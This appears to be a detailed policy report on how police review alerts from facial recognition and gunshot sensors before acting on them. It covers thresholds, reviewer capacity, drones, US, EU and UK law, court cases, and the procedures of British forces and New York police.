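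A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 90% are true. Because of the base-rate effect, the same score can correspond to very different probabilities on different days. In the earlier example, an upper limit of 99% would let the software act alone when 5,000 wanted people passed the camera, but not when 20 did.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can lead a system to act on alerts that a human should review. Suppose a system rates 1,000 alerts at 99.5% when only 95% of them are true. Acting on all of them would cause 50 wrongful stops at a total cost of 5,000, whereas reviewing them all without error would cost 1,000. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant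 errors. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Thresholds may also need to change over time. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) notes that, in early attempts on data that drift over time, a fixed reject threshold brought no significant improvement.

A police force also needs to know whether past alerts were correct to calibrate its handoff rule, but a rule that sends too few alerts to reviewers can leave it without that information. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or sends it to a human expert. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert checks it. If its estimate of its own accuracy is too high early on, it stops sending questions to the expert and the estimate is never corrected. The paper's algorithm avoids this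 by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until experts have checked enough answers. A police force could similarly send every alert from a new system to a reviewer at first, and later continue to send a random sample of the alerts that the software would dismiss.

### Should the score or the consequence decide?

A score-based trigger sends reviewers the doubtful alerts, where they are most useful. They add little to an alert that is almost certainly right, and approving hundreds of such alerts may teach them to approve the next one without looking. If reviewers are scarce, time spent on obvious matches also leaves less for doubtful ones. The software can apply the same limit to every alert, and a force can check afterwards whether it chose the limit well. A rule based only on consequences would treat a near-perfect match and a marginal one the same way whenever both might lead to an arrest.

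The first argument for consequence-based triggers is that police know whether the next step is a question or an armed stop, but can only estimate the probability that the alert is true. The software can also give a wrong match a high score, as it did with Thompson and his brother. *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) lists further concerns that a score cannot address, including whether police will use the technology for minor crimes and whether a result will prompt an officer to act immediately. Even a very high score doesn't make it reasonable to handcuff someone over a minor offence.

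The main problem is how much evidence a force would need before trusting a very high probability. If a system makes no errors in *n* checked alerts, the force can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 99%, it would need 300 checked alerts without an error, which London could collect in about two months. To support 99.99%, it would need 30,000, which would take London more than 14 years to collect, and London had ten errors in one year.

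A police force can rely on the system's score to decide when a human must take over for minor, reversible steps, where it can gather enough evidence to set the threshold. For arrests and armed stops, the rule should always require human review because of the consequences, however high the score. The force can still use a low score to add a second reviewer or move the alert up the queue.

### Reviewer capacity and time

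A rule that requires review will fail if nobody is free to do it. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per alert can handle at most 120 an hour, but alerts start to queue well below that rate. If 60 alerts an hour arrive at random times, the average wait is 15 seconds. At 108 an hour, the average wait is two and a quarter minutes, by which time someone walking at a normal pace is almost 200 metres away.

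Few facial recognition deployments come close to these numbers. Manchester averaged 11 alerts per deployment, and a force is more likely to run short of officers than of reviewers. A pair of officers who spend 15 minutes with each person can deal with four alerts an hour. British Transport Police tells planners to balance the size of the watchlist against the staff available to respond. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns against focusing on the share of wanted people that a system recognises, because this can produce more false alerts than staff can manage.

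Gunshot sensors produce sharper peaks in alerts, since fireworks can set off many in one evening. Average capacity is a poor guide to whether operators can handle these peaks. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to share work among people and software when each has a long-run limit. Its approach suits planning staffing over months better than handling a ten-minute surge.

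In the model by Saketos and colleagues, sending a case to an expert has a direct cost and also delays the cases behind it, so the decision to defer depends on the backlog. When the queue is full, the software's answer stands. Suppose a backlog raised the effective cost of a review in the earlier example from 1 to 10. The software would then dismiss alerts below 50% and act on those above 90%. It would send officers to alerts with up to a one in ten chance of being false, only because the reviewers were busy. That may be sensible for a service that answers routine questions, but police should not skip the review before a stop because the queue is full.

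The time available depends on how long officers can still respond. If they can reach people up to 50 metres beyond the camera, there are about 36 seconds for the software to process the face, the operator to review it and an officer to decide. OSAC describes a trade-off between showing the first image that passes the threshold and tracking the person for longer to show the best one. The better image helps the reviewer but leaves less time to act. OSAC also recommends briefly suppressing repeat alerts for the same person, so that one passer-by does not fill the queue.

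### What happens if nobody answers

If nobody reviews an alert in time, the main defaults are to hold it, drop it, or dispatch officers with a warning that it is unreviewed. The effects of each default differ greatly between an alert about a wanted shoplifter and one about reported gunfire.

| Default | Camera flags a wanted shoplifter | Sensor reports gunfire |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the alert | The person walks away within a minute or so | Help for a victim arrives later |
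| Dispatch with a warning | Officers may stop the wrong person over a minor offence | Help sets off at once, but officers may arrive expecting a gunman |
| Drop the alert | Police lose one chance of an arrest | A shooting may get no police response |

For the shoplifter, the best default is to hold the alert briefly, offer it to a second reviewer and then drop it. The police will probably have other chances to find the person, and the harm from waiting is small.

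For gunfire, dropping the alert is much harder to defend. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder* puts the share of gunfire not reported to police at roughly 80%. The company has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even if the true figure were much lower, many dropped alerts would have no emergency call to replace them. Holding the alert indefinitely has the same effect. The better default is to dispatch officers after a fixed time, perhaps a minute, with a warning.

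The warning must also change what officers do. The word "unreviewed" alone may mean little to an officer driving towards a possible shooting. It would be more useful to tell officers that a sensor detected a loud sound, nobody has confirmed gunfire, and there is no description of a suspect. They could then look for a victim without treating the first person they meet as the gunman.

### When the response starts before the review

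Some systems begin the police response before anyone has reviewed the alert. NEC, which supplies facial recognition software to British police forces, also sells a product that links that software to the police control room. NEC's *Removing delay from live facial recognition response* describes how the product creates an incident as soon as the software raises an alert. The product adds details from sources such as the Police National Computer, including warnings about the person, and deploys "appropriate resources".

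Opening an incident automatically does little harm in itself. It saves staff from relaying details over the radio, which takes time and introduces errors, and it gives the reviewer more information. The added details are more dangerous when the match is wrong, because officers could approach an innocent man with somebody else's history of violence on their screens, which might affect how they treat him. A force could let the software open the incident but keep the warnings provisional and hold the dispatch until a reviewer has compared the faces.

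Drones raise the same issue more sharply. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a briefing from an American centre that evaluates police technology, distinguishes launches by a pilot on site, launches by a remote pilot, and autonomous launches, which usually follow an alert from a sensor such as a gunshot detector. Current designs put the person at different points:

- In Omaha, a police pilot can launch a drone in about 20 seconds once a ShotSpotter reviewer has confirmed the gunshot, according to SoundThinking.
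- Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call* (2024) describes a Flock Safety system in which a camera detects a stolen car and an officer or dispatcher presses a button to send the drone.
- DroneDJ (2026) reports that Montevideo has connected its ShotSpotter network to drones that can launch automatically. If the launch waits for a published ShotSpotter alert, a reviewer has already checked the sound.
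- Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response* describes a design in which software validates the gunshot and launches a drone in under ten seconds.

*DFR Gunshot Response* (2026), by the drone manufacturer BRINC, argues for launching a drone early, as an automated response to "machine-generated calls", because an officer can arrive too late even when a sensor reports a shot instantly. An early launch may also improve later decisions. CJTTEC notes that drone video can help show whether someone reported to have a gun is actually holding a phone or a lighter.

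An unreviewed gunfire alert can justify sending a drone but not an armed stop, because a wrongful stop does far more harm than an unnecessary flight. Suppose an unnecessary flight does 2 units of harm, and a minute's head start at a real shooting brings 10 units of benefit. Launching before review is worthwhile if the probability of gunfire is above 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17%. If a wrongful armed stop does 10,000 units of harm and the benefit is the same, the probability would have to be above about 99.9%.

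Sending a drone would do more harm over a clinic or a protest, where people have more reason to object to police filming them. It would also do more harm if officers treated the launch as confirmation of the alert. A drone sent to fireworks will find people standing nearby, and the software in the design that Defense Advancement describes identifies humans but doesn't determine whether they are shooters, so officers watching the video still need evidence that someone has fired a gun.

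If a response starts before human review is finished, the review should continue, and the reviewer must be able to call the response back. A drone is fairly easy to recall because a pilot can turn it around. Recall is harder once the alert has reached patrol cars, a control room and a school principal, because the cancellation has to reach all of them. A force that allows early responses should therefore send the cancellation automatically to everyone who received the alert, and require anyone already responding to acknowledge it.

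## What does the law require a person to do before police act on an alert?

Few laws specify how police must review an alert, and most restrict what officers can do afterwards. American law mainly requires officers to have enough evidence for a stop or an arrest. EU law will require two people to confirm a face match, though member states can exempt their police. British law restricts decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", which the legislation does not define.

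### United States: enough evidence to stop or arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers can approach someone and ask questions without any evidence, as long as the person is free to leave. To detain someone briefly, they need reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court held in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that this suspicion must rest on "specific and articulable facts" and not a hunch. An arrest requires probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the suspect has committed a crime.

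Neither standard requires anyone to review an alert before police act on it. A court considers everything the officer knew at the time, including the alert and how reliable it was. A face match is therefore stronger evidence in a deployment where nearly every alert is correct than in one where two in five are wrong.

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and a database record can sometimes meet it. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a sheriff's deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate and found that the state had revoked the owner's driving licence. He stopped the truck without trying to see who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because he had no reason to think the driver was anyone but the owner. The Court added that the result would differ if an officer knew the owner was in his sixties and saw a driver in her twenties. So an officer can't ignore an obvious mismatch, but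 the Court did not require the deputy to look for one. A federal appeals court had been stricter about an unverified plate-reader alert in *Green v. San Francisco* (2014).

For arrests, many American police policies treat a face match as a lead. It tells a detective whom to investigate, and the detective must then find other evidence. DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the federal homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, recommends using matches "only as an investigative lead" and never as the sole basis for identifying someone or establishing probable cause. It also advises forces to:

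- review the top candidates by eye before focusing on one of them
- train staff to interpret similarity scores
- consider whether showing those scores makes reviewers too ready to accept a match
- set a minimum score, and override it only in an emergency.

These recommendations were never legally binding on state and local police, and they have since lost their political backing. President Biden required the report by executive order, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The Justice Department now keeps the report in its web archive, with a warning that the information may be outdated. Police forces can still adopt the recommendations as their own policy.

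Some states have turned similar rules into law. Washington's 2020 facial recognition statute requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It defines this as review by someone with the required training and the authority to alter the decision. Police may not use a match as the "sole basis to establish probable cause", though they can combine it with other evidence. They generally need a warrant for live identification unless there is an emergency, so a judge will often be involved before the software issues any alert. Colorado's 2022 law uses much the same definition of review and the same rule on probable cause.

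Maryland's 2024 law has stricter rules on evidence. A match can support probable cause only alongside other evidence that police obtained independently, and a trained person must verify the match before investigators use it.

The word "independently" matters because "sole basis" is a weak test on its own. Suppose a detective gets a face match from a blurred shop video, then puts the suspect's photograph in a line-up, and the shopkeeper picks it out. The match is no longer the sole basis for an arrest. But if the software matched an innocent man because he looks like the thief, the shopkeeper may pick him for the same reason. A phone record placing the suspect near the shop would be much better corroboration. In a 2024 legal settlement, Detroit accepted limits on arrests that rely on this kind of line-up.

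The state rules on probable cause also do little for someone whom police stop but do not arrest. If Washington officers lawfully used live facial recognition and treated a man as London officers treated Shaun Thompson, they would not break the "sole basis" rule, because they would not have arrested him. He would have to argue that they detained him without reasonable suspicion, or that nobody meaningfully reviewed the decision.

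### European Union: two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers remote biometric identification systems, which include live and retrospective facial recognition but not number-plate readers or gunshot sensors. Makers must design these systems so that the user takes no "action or decision" on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

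"Action" is a broad word that would seem to cover sending an officer to speak to someone, which the American rules on probable cause do not restrict. "Separately" also means more than a second signature. Two reviewers who each pass 10% of false alerts would together pass 1% if their errors were independent, but a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it. Under the Act's introductory text, however, the person operating the system can be one of the two reviewers, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough.

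The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this itself, because the exemption has to come from the law. But a national parliament could exempt its police entirely, and live deployments are the obvious candidate because an officer has perhaps half a minute to act. The rule may therefore protect people least there, even though a wrong match leads to a stop most quickly in that setting.

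Under Article 26(10), police who use facial recognition to search stored images for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. Running a still of an unknown burglar through a database would probably fall within that exception, while searching a city's stored video for a named suspect would not. Whether or not they need authorisation, police may not take a decision with an "adverse legal effect" based solely on the system's output.

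These two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the Omnibus as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use may have longer, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

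Two other rules already apply. Article 5 of the AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police since February 2025. It allows live use only for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime, and it bars any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The older Law Enforcement Directive covers police use of personal data more widely, including number plates. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

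An alert that officers almost always follow could count as a "solely" automated decision, even if a person decides whether to act on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar phrase in the general data protection rules. The case concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores and left banks to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case did not concern police, but a court could reason similarly about alerts.

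### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

An officer in England and Wales who arrests someone without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a case about a terrorism arrest, that the suspicion must be in the arresting officer's own mind. The grounds can come from a colleague, but a bare instruction to arrest someone is not enough. The wording of a handoff therefore matters legally. An officer told only to "arrest the man in the red coat" has nothing to assess. If the message adds that a camera matched the man to a robbery suspect, the officer can look at the images and ask questions.

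Data protection law adds a separate test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions by police, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Previously, police could not make a significant decision solely by automated means unless a law required or authorised it. Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect.

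The rules now depend on the kind of data. Biometric data used to identify someone are sensitive, so police cannot make a significant decision based on a face match without meaningful human involvement unless the person explicitly consents or the decision is required or authorised by law. It is not clear that a force's common-law powers to prevent and detect crime authorise automated decisions about whom to arrest, although English courts accept those powers as the basis for using live facial recognition.

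Because a number plate is not usually sensitive data, police may make a fully automated decision based on one if they tell the person about it and allow them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Police can skip these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Later review may work for a decision made on paper, but it is little help to a driver whom officers have already pulled out of a car.

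An arrest is clearly a significant decision, but a short conversation in the street probably isn't. A 20-minute detention with demands for fingerprints is much closer to an arrest. The Act doesn't set these boundaries, but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has offered some help. In June 2026 its guidance on automated decisions was still a draft, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), a summary for law enforcement bodies that it has since updated. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the draft in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. The person must:

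- review the decision while it can still change
- be able to alter the outcome
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes a person with "real influence" over a decision from a "rubber stamp". It was written about recruitment but interprets the same phrase.

### What the British courts have decided

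South Wales Police already had a version of the EU's two-person rule when Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged its use of live facial recognition. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before police stopped anyone because of a match. The force cited this "human failsafe" as part of its answer to the claim that it had not properly considered discrimination.

The Court of Appeal rejected that answer in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect different groups, and the force had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court pointed out that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying a stranger, and that English judges already warn juries about this. Human review might catch some errors, but the force could not use it to find out whether the software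 made more errors about women or black people.

The force's own figures could not show whether the system was biased. An officer had examined 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. About 82% of alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men, and many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces with very generic features. The officer saw no sign of bias, but he did not know how many women, or people of each ethnic group, had passed the cameras without an alert, so he could not compare error rates between groups. The supplier kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the court held that this did not excuse the force from its duty.

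Bridges also won on privacy grounds because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The next major case focused on those questions rather than on the quality of human review.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy's limits on purposes, watchlists and locations, taken together, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions (*Press Summary*, 2026). The judges quoted the policy's rules on reviewing alerts, but nobody had asked them to decide whether those rules were adequate. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026) argues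 in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was framed too narrowly and left significant questions unanswered.

The judgment therefore does not establish that officers treated Thompson lawfully. His original claim concerned the earlier policy, which was in force when they stopped him. Holgate and Farbey record that he withdrew that claim under an agreement that included a payment from the police. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that Thompson sought to appeal against the 2026 judgment.

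The London policy still has some legal force, because English public bodies must follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. Someone arrested by the Metropolitan Police on an alert alone could therefore rely on the policy as well as on the law of arrest. But the policy says officers "should" make further enquiries, which gives them more discretion than a statute that said "must". The force can also change its policy without Parliament's approval.

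### The framework announced in November 2026

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law requiring police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence. Police would have to test their technology independently for bias, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The government will also write a statutory code of practice for police.

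The announcement does not include human review among these safeguards. Only Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, mentions it there, welcoming "a real police officer making the final decision". The details may still require human review. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to the public consultation, promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology, and the code would be a natural place for rules about reviewing alerts.

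William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but said they lacked detail in several areas. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, which rules will go into the legislation and which into the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He also reports seeing differences between forces at recent live deployments. A national code could remove those differences, but only if it specifies what an officer must do with an alert. The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill.

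### An officer who confirms every match in two seconds

Suppose a trained officer reviews facial recognition alerts at a live deployment. She can reject any alert, but so far she has confirmed every one within two seconds. Colleagues then approach the person flagged.

| Rule | What it requires of her | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's "meaningful human review" | Training and authority to alter the decision | Yes, on the statute's definition |
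| US probable cause | Enough evidence for an arrest | Her confirmation adds little, because she used the same two images |
| EU Article 14(5) | Separate checks by two competent people | No, unless a colleague also checks or the law exempts her force |
| ICO draft guidance | A real review of the relevant data before the decision takes effect | Doubtful |
| Metropolitan Police policy | Considering whether the person, system or surroundings influenced the alert | Very doubtful |

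An officer who has agreed with every alert may still be checking each one carefully. At London's 2024–25 rate of one false alert in 208, an officer who handled 100 alerts would have about a 62% chance of seeing no false ones, so she could have been right every time. Over 1,000 alerts, that chance falls below 1%, so an officer who agreed with them all has almost certainly approved somebody who was not on the watchlist.

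Two seconds can be enough for an operator to see that one picture shows a teenager and the other a man of 50. But in that time she could hardly compare two similar faces, consider the lighting and remember that the watchlist image is ten years old. If she spends two seconds on every match, easy or hard, she probably isn't weighing the relevant data. Her training and authority show only that she could influence the decision. The ICO's test should depend on what she does with each alert, and on that basis her involvement is probably not meaningful.

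A proper check in the street could still make a later arrest lawful. If her colleagues compare the images again, ask the person's name and check it against police records, they may have reasonable grounds of their own. Those checks would not justify the earlier decision to approach the person, which rested on her two-second glance. The law on automated decisions may cover that approach, depending on how seriously it affects the person.

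Thompson's stop would probably pass a test of meaningful human involvement, because the officers near London Bridge were involved throughout. They looked at him, doubted the match and had the power to let him go. According to Big Brother Watch, they held him for more than 20 minutes and inspected him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. He needed a rule requiring them to end the stop once the evidence pointed to the wrong man.

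## How are facial recognition alerts handed to officers?

The law leaves most of the procedure to police forces, so their policies determine who compares the two faces, who can reject the match and how much the officer acting on it knows. British forces usually split the review of a live alert between someone at a screen and an officer near the camera. A search of stored images allows more time for review, but it gives a detective a name, and doubts about the match can be forgotten once the detective starts investigating that person.

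### Two reviewers for a live alert

The policy that British Transport Police wrote for its railway pilot, which began in February 2026, gives two people a part in each review. The operator runs the software and watches for alerts. The engagement officer works near the camera, in uniform or plain clothes, and approaches people. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The software displays the camera image and the watchlist image, with information about why police are interested in the person.
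2. The operator assesses the alert and can dismiss it as false.
3. If the operator passes it on, the engagement officer reviews it and makes the final decision.
4. An officer who decides to engage must first identify themselves as police.
5. Afterwards, the officer tells the operator what happened.

The policy is not quite consistent about the second and third steps. Its process summary has "the LFR Operator or LFR Engagement Officer" deciding whether to engage, but its role descriptions give the final decision to the engagement officer. The most sensible reading is that either can dismiss an alert, but only the engagement officer can act on one. The policy doesn't cover cases where the engagement officer wants to approach someone after the operator has rejected the match. The College of Policing defines the review, which it calls adjudication, as the engagement officer's assessment, supported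 "as needed" by the operator. Under that definition, an officer could go ahead without hearing the operator's doubts.

Splitting the work makes it possible to measure the operator separately. British Transport Police defines two false alert rates, one before the operator dismisses any alerts and one after. If the software wrongly flags ten people in a million and the operator dismisses six of them, the rate falls from 0.001% to 0.0004%, which means the operator passed 40% of the false alerts. The force tells staff to record and report both rates, but the figures it promises to publish after each deployment include just one "False Alert Rate", and it doesn't specify which.

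The policy sets no time limit for the review, but in practice the time available depends on how far the person has walked. The policy warns that acting on an alert always takes longer than the software's processing, because the operator has to assess the alert and pass it on.

### What reviewers should weigh

Reviewers must consider whether something other than a true match could have caused the alert. The College of Policing groups the possible causes as follows:

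- *Subject factors* concern the person, such as their sex or ethnicity, a head covering, or whether they were smoking, eating or looking down as they passed.
- *System factors* concern the software, such as its algorithm.
- *Environmental factors* include dim light, glare, rain and mist.

These are reasons to distrust an alert, but the definitions don't specify how much weight reviewers should give them. Suppose the camera records a man in a hood, looking down in the rain. The reviewer can see less of his face than usual, so the visible part should match more closely before she accepts the match. Another reviewer might consider the same factors, decide that the software had performed well despite them, and accept the match.

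Demographic factors are even harder to apply to a single alert. An officer may know that the software makes more errors with one group, but she can't tell from that whether a particular match is an error.

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance, requires trained staff to review alerts and leaves each force to write its own instructions for responding to them. These instructions differ slightly between forces. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) tells reviewers to consider the software's "confidence score" as well as the images. Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which took effect three days later, defines the operator and engagement officer in the same words as Devon & Cornwall's document.

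A score just above the threshold (0.64 in Devon and Cornwall) is a useful warning that the match may be wrong. A high score is riskier to show because it may reassure the reviewer when the software has found a close lookalike. A force could keep the benefit of the score and avoid most of that risk by showing it only after the reviewer has compared the faces and recorded a view.

### The expectation to engage

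Like the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police tells its officers that an alert "should not automatically lead to engagement". But it says they are "generally expected to engage" if the review and a risk assessment support doing so.

The two instructions are compatible if some alerts fail the review. But the policy doesn't specify how sure an officer has to be. An officer who thinks "that's him" and one who thinks "that might be him" could both conclude that the review supports an approach. The expectation then encourages the doubtful officer to approach, especially since the obvious way to settle a doubt about someone's identity is to ask.

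There is a decent case for officers approaching people when they are unsure of a match. A question takes a minute, and where true alerts greatly outnumber false ones, as in London, even a doubtful-looking match may well be right.

That case depends on the conversation staying short, though, and the policy's instructions on responding to alerts include no rule for ending it. Officers who approach someone because they "might be" a match need to know what would rule the match out. The force could keep its expectation for matches that the officer believes are right, and allow only a brief question when the officer is unsure. It could also require the officer to let the person go if a document or an obvious physical difference contradicts the match.

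### From a conversation to an arrest

An alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, so officers should carry out further checks. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* requires the officer to have reasonable grounds for thinking that the person committed an offence. Sometimes police only want to check that a person on the watchlist is obeying conditions set by a court, not to arrest them. The officer then relies on the common-law power to ask questions.

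British Transport Police makes the same exception as the Metropolitan Police when a person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait. It also reminds officers that refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime and does not automatically justify an arrest.

This reminder matters most when the match is wrong. Suppose the software flags an innocent man, and he declines to answer an officer's questions. His refusal is weak evidence, because plenty of innocent people dislike being stopped, so the officer still knows little more than what was in the alert. If she treats his refusal as corroboration and arrests him, the arrest will rest almost entirely on the alert.

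### Who can stop the deployment

A Silver Commander can suspend or end a British Transport Police deployment, as at the Metropolitan Police. Operators report concerns about the system's performance to the Bronze Commander, who runs the operation on the ground and passes them to Silver if necessary. The policy normally requires the Bronze Commander to be at the station, but not the Silver Commander, so an operator who notices a problem may have to go through Bronze to reach someone off site who can stop the deployment.

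Devon & Cornwall Police gives its Silver Commander examples of when to stop, including a crowd that blocks the camera's view, bad weather or light, and an incident that draws officers away. Operators will often notice the first two before anyone else. A force could let them pause alerts for a few minutes while a commander decides whether to stop.

### Searching stored images in England and Wales

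According to the Home Office, a trained operator and then the investigating officer check searches of the Police National Database. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, the policy for the force's own search system, gives much more detail about what such checks can involve.

The investigator must first try less intrusive ways of identifying the person, such as asking local officers, or explain why these methods would not work. An operator then runs the search, and the software returns a ranked list of "Potential Matches" with similarity scores. The force tells operators not to assume that even a highly ranked candidate is the right person. An operator who accepts a candidate calls it a "Viable Match" and writes a report explaining which facial features look alike. The report must also confirm that the operator considered the quality of both images, the lighting and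 the time between the two photographs.

Under the policy, an operator who is inclined to reject a candidate match because of something like poor lighting or an old photograph should consider asking a colleague for a second opinion first. The policy has no similar step before accepting a candidate.

If operators asked a colleague about every rejection, either reviewer could approve a match. In the earlier example of two reviewers, this would raise the share of false matches that get through from 10% to 19%. That increase may be acceptable in a murder inquiry with no other leads, but the extra errors would come from dim or old images, which operators probably judge least accurately.

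The investigator receives the operator's report with a standard warning. According to the warning, the operator believes the subject shows "good likeness" to the image, but this is not an expert comparison and does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence. The investigator must follow all viable lines of enquiry and record the reasons for any decision to take no further action. The warning does not require written reasons for pursuing the match, so an investigator with doubts may find it easier to pursue the match than to drop it.

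These safeguards may not all apply to searches of the national database. When Metropolitan Police staff use another organisation's search system, they must still have a permitted purpose, a suitable subject and a proportionate reason for searching. The force applies the rest of its policy, including the written report, only as far as is viable.

### How a likeness becomes a name

The force's standing library contains only custody photographs. Police normally know the names of the people in them, so the investigator has a name to look up once an operator accepts a match. The policy suggests checking the Police National Computer, comparing the match with other information in the case, and making local enquiries.

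When a detective searches for records on a man suggested by facial recognition, the results will describe him accurately whether or not he is the person in the video. For example, a detective investigating a shop theft might find that the man has a conviction for shoplifting and lives a mile from the shop. The conviction is weak evidence that he is the thief, because the software could only have picked somebody with a custody record. His address is slightly better evidence, though many other people in the image library may live nearby.

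A good check is likely to give a different answer if the match is wrong. For example, the detective could find out where the man was at the time of the theft. If he was at work 100 miles away, the match is wrong even if the faces look very similar.

According to the policy, a constable may consider whether a Viable Match provides reasonable grounds for suspicion. It likens this to an officer comparing two photographs by hand and deciding that they show the same person. The comparison is a little misleading, because an officer comparing photographs by hand usually has some other reason for looking at the second one. The software chose its candidate from a large library because the face was similar, so the two images would probably look alike even if the real thief were not in the library.

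The force can also provide a facial comparison that meets the standard for evidence, but it offers this after charge. By then the man may have spent time in custody because of the weaker comparison.

### New York's longer chain of review

In New York, more people handle the software's results before they reach the detective. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy the department revised in February, gives only specially trained staff, called facial recognition investigators, access to the software. A detective sends them an image and a case number. One investigator confirms that the search has a permitted purpose, runs it, and compares each candidate with the image feature by feature, including the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos.

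Other facial recognition investigators then review any proposed match, and a supervisor gives final approval. If they disagree, the supervisor tells staff to investigate further. If the supervisor does not approve a match, the detective gets a negative report.

With the same error rates as in that example, three independent reviewers who all had to agree would pass one in a thousand false matches and reject about 6% of true ones. New York's reviewers are not fully independent, because the second and third know that a colleague has already proposed the match.

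The detective receives a "possible match report" with the original image and a notice that the match does not amount to probable cause and needs further investigation. The NYPD does not list the reviewer's reasons, the similarity score, the other candidates or any disagreement among the reviewers as part of the report. A London detective gets a match that fewer people have checked, but with a fuller explanation of why the operator accepted it. A better procedure would keep New York's additional reviewers and have them explain their decisions as fully as the London operator does.

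The detective may also learn the candidate's name before the supervisor's final review. The policy describes the steps in two slightly different orders, but both put the candidate's background check before that review. The policy assigns the check to the detective who requested the search, who could hardly do it without knowing who the candidate is. If the supervisor then rejects the match, the detective has already spent time learning about the candidate. Having someone else do the background check before the supervisor decides would avoid this.

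The New York policy is stricter about stops than the American state laws that deal only with probable cause. Under the policy, a match alone is not a basis for a stop, an arrest or a search warrant, so a detective needs other grounds even to detain someone briefly.

### Searches on an officer's phone

An officer can also photograph someone with a phone and search for the face immediately, as South Wales and Gwent police do. Unless another rule prevents it, the same officer decides to search, reviews the result and acts on it.

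An officer checking someone in person has some advantages over someone watching a live feed. The officer can take a clearer picture, compare the result with the person's actual face and ask questions, and is less rushed. But the officer may already suspect the person, and nobody else has to agree that the faces match.

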